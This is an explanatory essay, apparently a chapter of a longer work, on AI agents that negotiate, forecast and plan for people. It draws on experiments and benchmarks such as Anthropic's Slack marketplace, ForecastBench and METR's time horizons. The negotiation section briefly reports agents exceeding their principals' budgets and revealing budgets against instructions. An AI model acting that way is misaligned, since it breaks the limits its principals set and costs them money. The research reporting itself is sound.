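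Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they would buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each employee had $100 to spend, which Anthropic paid out afterwards, plus what they earned from sales and minus what they spent. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the company's messaging service, without being able to consult the employees, who couldn't intervene.

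Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In two copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants handed over the goods afterwards for only one copy, in which every agent used Opus. Anthropic didn't tell them which copy it was, or how the copies differed, until they had completed a survey.

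In the real market, the agents closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listings. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for a service like it. The short interviews left gaps, and one agent bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned.

### What the stronger model was worth

| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
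| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received when selling | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price paid when buying | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The median item sold for $12, so the stronger model was worth about a fifth of that to a buyer or a seller.

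To isolate the model's effect on prices, the researchers compared sales of the same item in different copies of the market. A broken folding bicycle went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. Opus also started higher on a lab-grown ruby, asking for $60 and getting $65 after competing bidders pushed up the price, while Haiku asked for $40 and settled for $35.

These comparisons can include only items that sold. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, some of its advantage came from searching rather than haggling, though the person it represents profits either way.

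### Whether people noticed

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one of the two mixed markets and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

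Anthropic concludes that people disadvantaged by such gaps might not realise it. That seems likely, but the survey is weaker evidence than it looks. The result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred Opus, so the survey could easily have missed a modest preference. The fairness averages could also hide complaints, because if the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, the ratings of underpaid Haiku sellers and overcharged Haiku buyers would have cancelled out.

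However, survey participants saw the results of all four copies before ranking them, so the gap was easier to see than it would be in an ordinary market. There, someone who sells a bicycle for $38 never finds out that another agent would have got $65.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Items from sellers who wanted aggressive bargaining sold for about $6 more, but mostly because those sellers had named higher asking prices in their interviews. After allowing for that, the researchers found no statistically significant effect on selling prices. They also found none on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid. With 69 people, though, the study may have been too small to reveal a modest effect. In Project Swap, too, the choice of model mattered far more than instructions to be ruthless. In *Agentic Interactions*, however, people's instructions did seem to affect results.

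The participants were volunteers from the company that made the models, and they traded cheap goods with colleagues. One wanted people to think of him as "nice and not a haggler". A company that negotiates for profit would give its agent very different instructions, so the gap between strong and weak models could be larger in commercial deals.

### Weak buyers and weak sellers

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated a more commercial market. Nine models played both buyer and seller against one another, haggling over real products from electronics to cars and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price, and the right result was no deal when the budget was below cost.

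Of the nine models tested, OpenAI's o3 was the best all-round negotiator and GPT-3.5 the worst. Newer models have replaced all nine, so this ranking is out of date, but the results still illustrate how a mismatch between agents can affect the price. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, played both sides, the buyer got an average of 6% off the retail price. Three weaker models got only 3% to 5% off when they bought from DeepSeek-R1, and gave discounts of 11% to 17% when they sold to it.

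The harm to sellers is greater than it looks from those percentages. Suppose a shop pays $800 for a television that retails for $1,000. It makes $140 at a 6% discount, but only $30 at a 17% discount. A shopper with a weak agent would lose much less on the same television, between $10 and $30.

Some agents broke their limits. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over the buyer's budget about 12% of the time and GPT-3.5 about 6%, compared with 3% or less for six of the other seven models. These two models also sold below cost most often. Overspending was worst when the buyer's budget was low.

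Other agents stayed within budget but paid more than the retail price. This usually happened when the buyer had money to spare. The seller's agent asked early about the buyer's budget, the buyer's agent revealed it despite instructions to do so only if necessary, and the seller's agent raised its price to match.

Agents with larger budgets also negotiated smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents settle too early when they have money to spare. Part of the gap is automatic, though, because an agent with a budget 10% below the retail price can't accept a discount of less than 10% without overspending.

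### Do newer models close the gap?

Two studies from 2026 tested newer models in similar ways. They found that strong models made fewer blunders, but that models still differed greatly in how much they won.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same 1,800 price negotiations against a programmed opponent, so no model faced an easier opponent than another. All the models except GPT-4o-mini, an old model, closed more than nine in ten of the deals that could benefit both sides. None broke its price limit or another important rule in more than about 2% of negotiations. But GPT-4o-mini won only 19% of the available gain, and the other models' shares ranged from 52% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. On the $80 gain from the student's bicycle, that range would be about $42 to $56.

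In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents over supply contracts. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 negotiated with the smaller GPT-5-mini, it won 52% of the gain as the buyer and 65% as the seller, partly by holding out longer when selling.

The stronger model didn't always win when the two came from different companies. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a flagship model, kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to flagship models from OpenAI and Google. Someone who picks an agent for its general ability may therefore find that it bargains poorly.

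Weak models made nearly all the loss-making deals. One side accepted a loss in 36% of negotiations between two GPT-4o-mini agents, but never when a flagship model negotiated with a copy of itself. Yet GPT-4o-mini never broke its price limit in the test by Zhang and colleagues, where the limit was a single number. The supply contracts required it to calculate an expected profit. A principal with a weak agent may be safer giving it a price limit than a rule that involves arithmetic.

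### Patience as a source of power

A negotiator who loses less by waiting can hold out for more, however skilled the other side is. Rubinstein (1982) calculated how much more in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, using a model in which two people take turns proposing how to split a gain until one accepts.

Each person has a discount factor, δ (delta), which measures patience. At 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now. Let *x* be the share that the first mover gets when she proposes, and *y* the share that the other person gets when he proposes. Their discount factors are δ₁ and δ₂. Neither should offer more than the other could get by waiting one round:

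- She offers him 1 − *x* = δ₂*y*.
- He would offer her 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*.

Solving the two equations gives *x* = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

Suppose the student and her neighbour know each other's reservation prices, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. If she makes the first offer, she gets 53% of the $80 gain and pays $198 for the bicycle. If her factor is 0.99 and his is still 0.9, she gets 92% and pays $167. She would still get 91% if he made the first offer, so her patience matters far more than the order of offers. In theory, she never has to wait, because he knows that she could and agrees at once.

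People don't bargain quite as this theory predicts. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* reports an experiment with unequal discount factors in which learning and fairness also affected the results, and players tended to refuse lopsided offers. AI agents also tend towards an even split. In one setting that Liang and Xu tested, theory predicted that an impatient buyer would get about 13% of the gain, but she got 40%. When the buyer was patient, theory predicted about 91%, but she got 71%.

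Patience still affected the split much more than the model's strength did. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, patience explained about 14% of the variation in buyers' shares, while the model's tier (flagship, mid-tier or basic) explained about 1%. Most of the variation had other sources, and the buyer's average share differed widely between companies' models.

Agents don't always use their advantages. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that most models it tested took little account of how good their alternatives were or how soon they needed a deal. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and models conceded more from a strong position than from a weak one.

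### Can an agent make its principal patient?

An agent doesn't get bored or have to go back to work, so it can spare its principal the effort of haggling. This can make her more patient if she wanted to settle quickly to avoid that effort, but not if she wanted to settle quickly because she needs what she is bargaining for.

Rubinstein also analysed bargaining in which each round has a fixed cost, and the side with the lower cost takes everything or almost everything. Suppose each round costs the student $2 worth of her time and costs her neighbour one cent for his agent. In theory, she gets at most one cent of the $80 gain because his agent could outlast her, though in practice she could refuse to haggle and buy from the shop. A customer with ten minutes left in her lunch break faces a similar problem with a company's chatbot, and having her own agent would largely solve it.

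An agent is less help to a tenant who has to find a new flat by Friday. It can exchange a hundred offers with the landlord's agent in a morning, but it can't postpone the deadline. Faster bargaining doesn't remove the landlord's advantage either. Suppose each day's delay reduces the value of a deal by 10% for the tenant and 1% for the landlord. The landlord gets 92% of the total gain if there is one offer a day and his side makes the first, and still gets 91% if there is an offer every second, whoever goes first.

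The tenant could tell her agent to bargain as if she were patient. Liang and Xu distinguish this "strategic" patience, which a principal can choose, from "economic" patience, which reflects her real cost of waiting. When sellers had a real discount factor of 0.7, seven of the nine models earned them more on average when told to use 0.9. The best instruction for buyers varied by model.

But the researchers presented the other side's discount factor to each agent as fact, so neither could suspect a bluff. If every principal exaggerated, agents would presumably stop believing one another. A landlord may also know when the tenant's current lease ends.

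### Who gets the stronger agent

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways access to agents can be unequal. People may differ in whether they can use an agent at all, how good their agents are, and how many they can run at once.

Cheap agents could narrow existing gaps in bargaining power. Companies already employ people to negotiate with customers, but few customers could pay someone to argue over a phone bill. A cheap agent would give them a skilled negotiator that they could instruct in ordinary words. It might also be nearly as good as the best one. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B, a model that anyone can download, won 64% of the available gain. That was more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 won and only five percentage points less than the best model.

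But other forces could widen the gaps. Sharp and colleagues expect suppliers to offer basic agents cheaply and charge more for better planning, greater reliability or large numbers of agents. A large company can also use its own data to improve its agent, which a household can't do. And the Gemma result may overstate how well free services would perform, because Zhang and colleagues set each model to its highest available level of reasoning, which costs more to run. When they based the negotiations on real Amazon prices, the stronger models tended to do better than before and the weaker ones worse.

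The gap in what people pay can shrink even when the rich have better agents. Suppose a confident customer has haggled her internet bill down to $55 a month, while a shy one pays the full price of $70. If a premium agent gets the confident customer's bill down to $50 and a free agent gets the shy customer's down to $58, the gap shrinks from $15 to $8. But if the provider then raises its full price to $80 to make up for the discounts, anyone without an agent is worse off than before.

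Whether a better agent is worth paying for also depends on the size of the deal. Few people would pay $5 for a better agent to buy a $12 lamp, but many might pay it for help negotiating a year's rent. If suppliers charged for their best agents per negotiation instead of by subscription, people with little money could still use them when the stakes were high.

Even if everyone had the same agent, some people would still bargain from a weaker position. A household without savings may have to accept a bad offer that a household with savings could turn down while it waited for a better one. Cheap agents will probably narrow differences in bargaining skill more than differences in patience or alternatives.

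*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies. One is a basic agent service for everyone. The other is a credential system that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Matching agents by ability could work for people selling bicycles to each other. It is harder to apply to a broadband company, because a customer with a weak agent still needs to deal with the company, which would have to use a weaker agent with her. The paper treats it as an open question whether inequality between agents is worse than existing kinds of inequality, and argues that agents could greatly reduce the power online platforms hold over their users.

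Sharp and colleagues suggest tracking whether agents make bargaining more or less equal by measuring their use by income and region, and by testing free agents against premium ones. If cheap agents are making bargaining more equal, their use should spread to poorer households and the performance gap should shrink as models improve. If wealthier people are buying a lasting advantage, the gap should persist, especially in large deals, and those who can afford to run more agents should benefit from doing so.

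Neither measure would show what people end up paying. To find out, researchers could randomly assign households no agent, a free one or a premium one, then have them renegotiate the same kind of phone or broadband contract with real providers. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment every year or so and record the full price as well as the discounts, in case providers were charging people without agents more to cover the savings of people with them.

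## Leaving forecasts and plans to AI

A household renegotiating its broadband contract has to consider that it may move house before the contract ends, or that the provider may raise its prices. An agent can estimate the chance of each, but the household still has to decide what to do. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) divides a decision into prediction, which means using available information to work out what is likely to happen, and judgement, which means finding out how much each outcome would matter to the person deciding.

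### One forecast, two choices

Ana and Ben both see a forecast of a 30% chance of rain. Each would pay $2 to avoid carrying an umbrella all day. Ana has a job interview in her only suit and would pay $40 not to get soaked. Ben is wearing old jeans and would pay $3. Going without an umbrella would cost Ana $12 on average and Ben 90 cents, so she should take one and he shouldn't.

Ana and Ben each have a threshold chance of rain above which carrying an umbrella is worthwhile. It equals the cost of carrying the umbrella divided by the cost of getting wet, which is 5% for Ana and 67% for Ben. If the forecast rose to 45%, neither would change their decision. A perfect forecast would save Ana $1.40 a day on average, because she could leave the umbrella at home on dry days, but it would save Ben only 30 cents.

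Standard decision theory assumes that Ana already knows these costs. Agrawal and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, someone chooses between a safe option of known value and a risky one that she hasn't yet thought through. For example, a family can return to a lake that it values at 60, or visit a city that would be worth 100 if the family enjoyed it and 0 if not. The city is equally likely to be hot or mild. The family hasn't worked out whether it would enjoy the city in either kind of weather, so it puts the chance of enjoying it at 50% in each case. The table shows the average value of the family's holiday.

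| | No forecast | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The family hasn't thought about the city | 60 | 60 |
| The family knows how it would like the city in each kind of weather | 70 | 80 |

The forecast has a value of 10 to a family that knows whether it likes heat, and no value to one that doesn't know. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that prediction and judgement make each other more valuable, as long as judgement isn't too difficult.

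### When the agent supplies the judgement too

A weather app shows Ana the chance of rain, and she decides what to do about it. An agent that orders taxis for her in wet weather also has to decide how high that chance must be before it orders one.

Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts whether a card payment is fraudulent. If the bank's software refuses any payment with more than a 5% chance of fraud, it treats approving a fraudulent payment as 19 times as bad as refusing a genuine one. A customer stranded at a petrol station at midnight might choose a very different ratio, but she never sees the bank's. Similarly, an agent might sign a family up to a two-year broadband contract because it predicts only a 20% chance that they will move. That decision also depends on a judgment that only the bills and the exit fee matter.

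In their 2019 model, Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only humans could exercise judgement. A language-model agent can now try to predict a principal's judgement from a conversation. The prediction may be wrong. In Project Swap, for example, agents often misjudged their principals' taste in books. A principal who doesn't trust the agent's prediction of her judgement can ask for the probability of an event and decide for herself, or put a threshold in the mandate, such as "order a taxi if the chance of rain is above 10%".

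### How an AI forecasting system works

The simplest AI forecaster is a language model that reads a question and replies with a probability. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, puts this at one end of a scale. At the other end are agents that search the web repeatedly and add what they find to their notes before they answer.

Suppose the household wants to know whether its provider will raise the price of its flexible plan within a year. The question first needs a precise definition of a rise, such as an increase in the list price on the provider's website, so that the end of a temporary discount doesn't count.

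The system then retrieves information. In the system described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), each agent chooses its searches as it goes along, which worked far better than a fixed set of searches. Good retrieval can find obscure sources. An agent from the start-up Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the company.

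The next step is to find the base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. If the provider raised its price in seven of the past ten years, 70% is a sensible starting estimate. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments, builds this habit into the prompt for its own bots. It instructs them to state the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and a scenario for each answer, and to give extra weight to the status quo.

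A model can give different answers to the same question, so the system makes several estimates. Five runs might produce 60%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 90%. The simplest way to combine them is to take the median, 75%. *AIA Forecaster* instead describes a supervisor agent that reads the reasoning behind each estimate, looks for disagreements and runs more searches to settle them. It might find that the 90% estimate had counted the end of a discount as a price rise.

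The last step is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it gives a 75% chance happen about 75% of the time. If they happen 84% of the time, the system was too cautious and should adjust its answers. One method, extremizing, raises the odds to a power. A 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1, and 3 to the power of 1.5 is about 5.2, or a probability of 84%. *AIA Forecaster* shows that some versions of extremizing are mathematically the same as Platt scaling, a standard statistical correction. The right power has to be estimated from past questions, and it may not suit new ones.

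Developers can also test an AI on old questions using only the information available at the time, which human forecasters can't do because they can't forget what happened next. However, the AI's search results may reveal the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, notes that the AIA system's narrow lead over expert humans came from this kind of test. The system's developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results.

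### Keeping score

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across many questions, and lower is better. A 30% forecast of rain scores 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

If the true chance of rain is 30%, a forecast of *p* has an average squared error of (*p* − 0.3)² + 0.21. Reporting the true chance minimizes this error, but even a perfect forecaster would average 0.21. Some questions are harder than others, so comparing two forecasters is fair only if both answered the same questions.

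It also takes many questions to tell two good forecasters apart. Good Judgment, a company that sells predictions by "superforecasters" (people with outstanding forecasting records), compared them with the prediction market Polymarket on 16 US Senate races. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives the superforecasters a score of 0.086 and the market 0.101, where lower is better, assuming the Democrat wins an uncalled race in Alaska. Almost two-fifths of that gap comes from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%.

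### AI against the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its questions come from data series such as share prices and from prediction markets and similar platforms. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, GPT-4.5 was the best model, but its Brier score of 0.101 was worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. The institute expected AI to catch up in late 2026.

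In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI models had probably matched superforecasters on that benchmark. A system from Cassi AI led the main table. The institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and that system (p = 0.41) or entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14 to 0.16). These results are consistent with equal skill, but also with a modest human lead.

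One serious objection to ForecastBench's comparison of AI with superforecasters is that the superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024, so the institute that runs it has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls this a comparison with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

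The other objection concerns the market questions, where entrants receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse than that price by 11 August. None had reliably beaten it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. An entrant could have come close to the top of the table on those questions by copying the price. An AI forecast is probably more useful where no market exists, as with one provider's broadband prices.

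Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores so far. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear human win? |
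|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The teams now perform too similarly to tell which is better, though the best individual humans still beat every bot. Nine of the ten professionals did so in spring, and four did in summer.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, who forecast such things as the price of Brent crude oil. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four well-funded start-ups. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and Telling the Future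 compares such results to exhibition matches.

Together, these results are strong evidence that top human forecasters no longer have a large lead on short-range questions. The evidence that AI has overtaken them is much weaker. For most users, cost matters more than ranking. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, the Hindustan Times reports, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy. Another start-up, Mantic, has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its industry, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

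### The forecasts that decisions need

Most decisions need a conditional forecast, which estimates what will happen for each option the principal could choose. Rain is easier to forecast because it doesn't depend on whether Ana takes an umbrella. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think top superforecasters are still ahead.

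A correct conditional forecast can still mislead. Households that sign two-year broadband contracts probably move less often than others, because people who expect to move avoid long contracts. An agent could therefore correctly predict that a family is less likely to move if it signs, but wrongly infer that signing would make the family stay. It is hard to test whether an agent understands the difference, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on.

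AI's long-range forecasts have hardly any track record. The Metaculus Cup lasts four months, and competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to be tested over years. An agent that advises on a 25-year mortgage has to look much further ahead than these tournaments do.

### People forecasting with AI help

Many people will use an AI forecast as advice. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested this in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) by asking 991 people to answer six forecasting questions each. Some had an AI assistant told to reason like a superforecaster. Others had one the researchers had made overconfident and prone to ignoring base rates. A control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

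People with either of the stronger assistants were between 24% and 28% more accurate than the control group. Oddly, the deliberately bad adviser helped almost as much as the good one. There were only six questions, so a single one can change the results. Without one question that had unusual results, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%, but the researchers made that comparison only after seeing the data.

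The assistants ran on GPT-4-era models, which were much worse than superforecasters. Now that the best systems are about as good as superforecasters, a better experiment would test whether people improve an AI's forecast by editing it. In the chip-trading game, players who altered their adviser's proposals often made the trades smaller, and people editing forecasts could do something similar. People may also defer to an adviser that is wrong.

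### When everyone's forecast is wrong in the same way

Averaging works because forecasters make different mistakes. Suppose *n* forecasters each have a typical error of σ (sigma), and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two of their errors. The variance of the average is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

Adding forecasters shrinks only the second term. If the typical error is 10 and the errors are unrelated, 100 forecasters reduce it to 1. With a correlation of 0.6, they reduce it only to 7.8.

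| Number of forecasters | Typical error, ρ = 0 | Typical error, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 7.8 |

Language models are trained on much the same text and given much the same news, so they probably make many of the same errors. Combining their forecasts still helps. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the median forecast of twelve models was about as accurate as a human crowd. But in the Metaculus tournament of spring 2026, larger teams of bots did little better than pairs. The best bot scored −4.51 against the professionals on its own, and teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2.

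Larger teams did worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Correlation can't explain the decline, because it only limits the benefit of adding forecasters, but the extra bots were also less skilled. One builder deliberately added a model whose errors differed from the rest, which, according to the formula, should help more than adding another copy of the best model.

Forecasts about AI itself may show the same problem. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open mathematics questions, that year. Astral Codex Ten lists this among forecasts that underestimated AI. Some of the experts it consulted think these underestimates may amount to a single large error, since progress in one area of AI tends to come with progress in others. If so, asking more forecasters would not have exposed the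 error.

Shared errors matter more as more people rely on the same few models. If a hundred café owners each guess how many customers a festival will bring, some will order too much bread and others too little. If they all use one model and its forecast is 40% too high, they will all order too much and throw bread away. When only one café makes an error that large, its neighbours have room to take its surplus or make up its shortage.

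### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast can also affect the outcome it predicts once people act on it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out a general theory of this in *Performative Prediction*.

In a hypothetical street market, ten traders come whatever the organiser forecasts, each with one stall. One more comes for every two stalls in the forecast, because a bigger market attracts more shoppers. If *f* is the forecast number of stalls and *y* is the actual number, then *y* = 10 + 0.5*f*. A forecast of 10 brings 15 traders, and a forecast of 15 the next time brings 17 or 18. Only a forecast of 20 is correct, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

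Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast "stable", since a forecaster who sees the results has no reason to change it. In this example, each new forecast halves the remaining gap, so repeated correction leads to 20. A perfect record at that point wouldn't show that 20 traders had wanted to come anyway, because half of them came in response to the forecast.

Acting on a forecast can also make it wrong. If navigation agents predict a 30-minute delay on a bridge, some drivers take another route, and the delay may be only 15 minutes. Suppose the delay is 30 − 0.5*f*, where *f* is the forecast in minutes. The stable forecast is 20 minutes, and repeatedly replacing the forecast with the resulting delay will converge on it. But if most drivers use the same forecast and react more strongly, so that the delay is 60 − 2*f*, the stable forecast is still 20 minutes, but each correction increases the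 error. A forecast of 21 minutes leads to delays of 18, 24, 12 and then 36 minutes. The agents would keep sending drivers to whichever road had been clear the day before. Pricing algorithms that respond to one another can create similar feedback.

An agent's forecasts are hard to score when it acts on them. Suppose an agent puts the chance that a birthday present will arrive late at 80%, pays for express delivery, and the present arrives on time. The forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.64, even though acting on it may have prevented the delay. It would be fairer to score the forecast on whether the present would have been late with standard delivery, but nobody can know that. Forecasting tournaments mostly avoid this problem because few people act on the forecasts, so a good tournament record is only indirect evidence of how well an agent forecasts the results of its own actions.

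### How an agent plans

Some tasks involve dozens of decisions that depend on each other. For example, a family might ask an agent to arrange its move to another city by 1 June.

The agent first breaks the goal into steps and works out their order, which is called decomposition. It has to end the old lease, hire a van, arrange broadband and redirect the post. The broadband engineer can't enter the new flat until the family has the keys, so that visit depends on the date in the new lease.

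As an agent carries out a plan, it checks that each step worked. When it books a moving van, for example, a "request received" page doesn't mean that the company has accepted the booking. An agent that treats that page as confirmation may not discover the mistake until moving day.

The agent has to revise the plan when something changes. If the new landlord delays the keys by a week, the agent must rebook the van and the engineer and perhaps extend the old lease, but it can leave other steps alone. Revising the plan is easier if the agent has recorded why each step has its date. An agent that has stored only "engineer, 2 June" may not detect that the booking no longer makes sense.

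### Small errors over many steps

If every step of a plan must succeed, and the steps are equally reliable with independent errors, the plan's chance of success is the reliability of one step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

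An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right completes only about 60% of 50-step plans if it can't recover from mistakes. If it notices and repairs four out of five errors, its effective reliability rises to 99.8% a step, and it completes about 90% of them. Recovery can be as valuable as accuracy, but only for errors that the agent notices and can undo. It can correct a wrong date in a draft email more easily than it can undo a non-refundable van booking.

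Errors may not be independent either. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a long, simple task along with the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so that only execution could go wrong. Models were more likely to make mistakes when the record of their work already contained some. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this, but for the others, the table above would be too optimistic.

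### What tests of long tasks show

The best-known measurements come from the research organisation METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a horizon of just under an hour. The best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and models released since the study can complete far longer tasks.

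A 50% success rate is too low for a task like moving house. At 80% reliability, the same model's horizon was only about 15 minutes. Toby Ord (2025) offered a simple explanation in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* If each extra minute of a task carries the same risk of a fatal error, the chance of success halves every time the task grows by the length of the 50% horizon, as in radioactive decay. With a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, this predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, fairly close to the measured figure. It also predicts that the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of less than a minute. That last figure is an extrapolation, but a long horizon clearly doesn't make an agent dependable on every shorter task.

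The tests also leave out much of what makes an errand difficult. Most of METR's tasks had a clear goal that software could check, and no one changed the plans halfway through. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the set. The horizon measures how long a person would need to do a task, so it doesn't show how long an agent can work unattended or how much damage it does when it fails.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is closer to an open-ended job. An agent runs a simulated vending machine for months of simulated time, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best models of the time made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Some agents misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, then went further and further off task and rarely recovered. These models are now old, so the failure rates are out of date. The pattern is still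 worth testing for, because an average profit can hide occasional severe failures.

Someone who delegates a long plan can limit the effect of errors by checking it in stages. Suppose an agent must complete 50 steps, each with a 99% chance of success. If a person checks only at the end and any failure means starting again, the agent needs 83 steps on average to get a correct result. If the person checks after every ten steps and the agent repeats only the failed group, it needs 55. The checks take up the person's time, and they work only for steps that the agent can repeat. In the house move, the best time to check is just before the agent gives notice on the old flat.

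## Markets in which most participants are agents

Much of the work of moving house is finding companies, agreeing terms and making sure they turn up. Economists call the cost of this work transaction costs. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase used them to explain why companies exist. A bakery could buy every hour of baking and every delivery from whoever was cheapest that day, but it employs staff because arranging all those deals would cost more than telling employees what to do.

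Suppose a bakery's staff driver costs $150 a day, with $100 going to wages and $50 to the manager's time. Couriers would charge $105, but finding them, haggling and checking their work would take $65 of the manager's time, for a total of $170, so the bakery keeps its driver. If an agent did that work for $5, the total for couriers would fall to $110 and the driver would lose his job.

Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to cut transaction costs dramatically, because software may soon learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor them at very little extra cost. They therefore predict big changes in what firms do themselves and what they buy from others. It is less clear whether firms will buy more or do more themselves, because agents could also reduce the cost of managing employees. If an agent planned the driver's route and logged his hours, and this cut the manager's $50 to $5 as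 well, the driver would cost $105 and keep his job.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that slow communication and shirking have limited the size of firms run by people, and that agents may have neither problem. In one model they discuss, falling coordination costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few giants, each active in many industries. They add that such giants would not necessarily harm consumers.

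The savings also depend on whether agents from different companies can communicate. Rothschild expects this to become the main bottleneck once people control their own data, and large platforms profit from limiting such communication. Agents complete well under 1% of purchases, so nobody can measure any of these effects yet.

### Bargaining over noise

Coase extended his argument to nuisances in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). If bargaining cost nothing, a factory and its neighbours could agree on a price for smoke without a regulator. In practice, bringing everyone together costs too much, so governments ban or tax the smoke instead.

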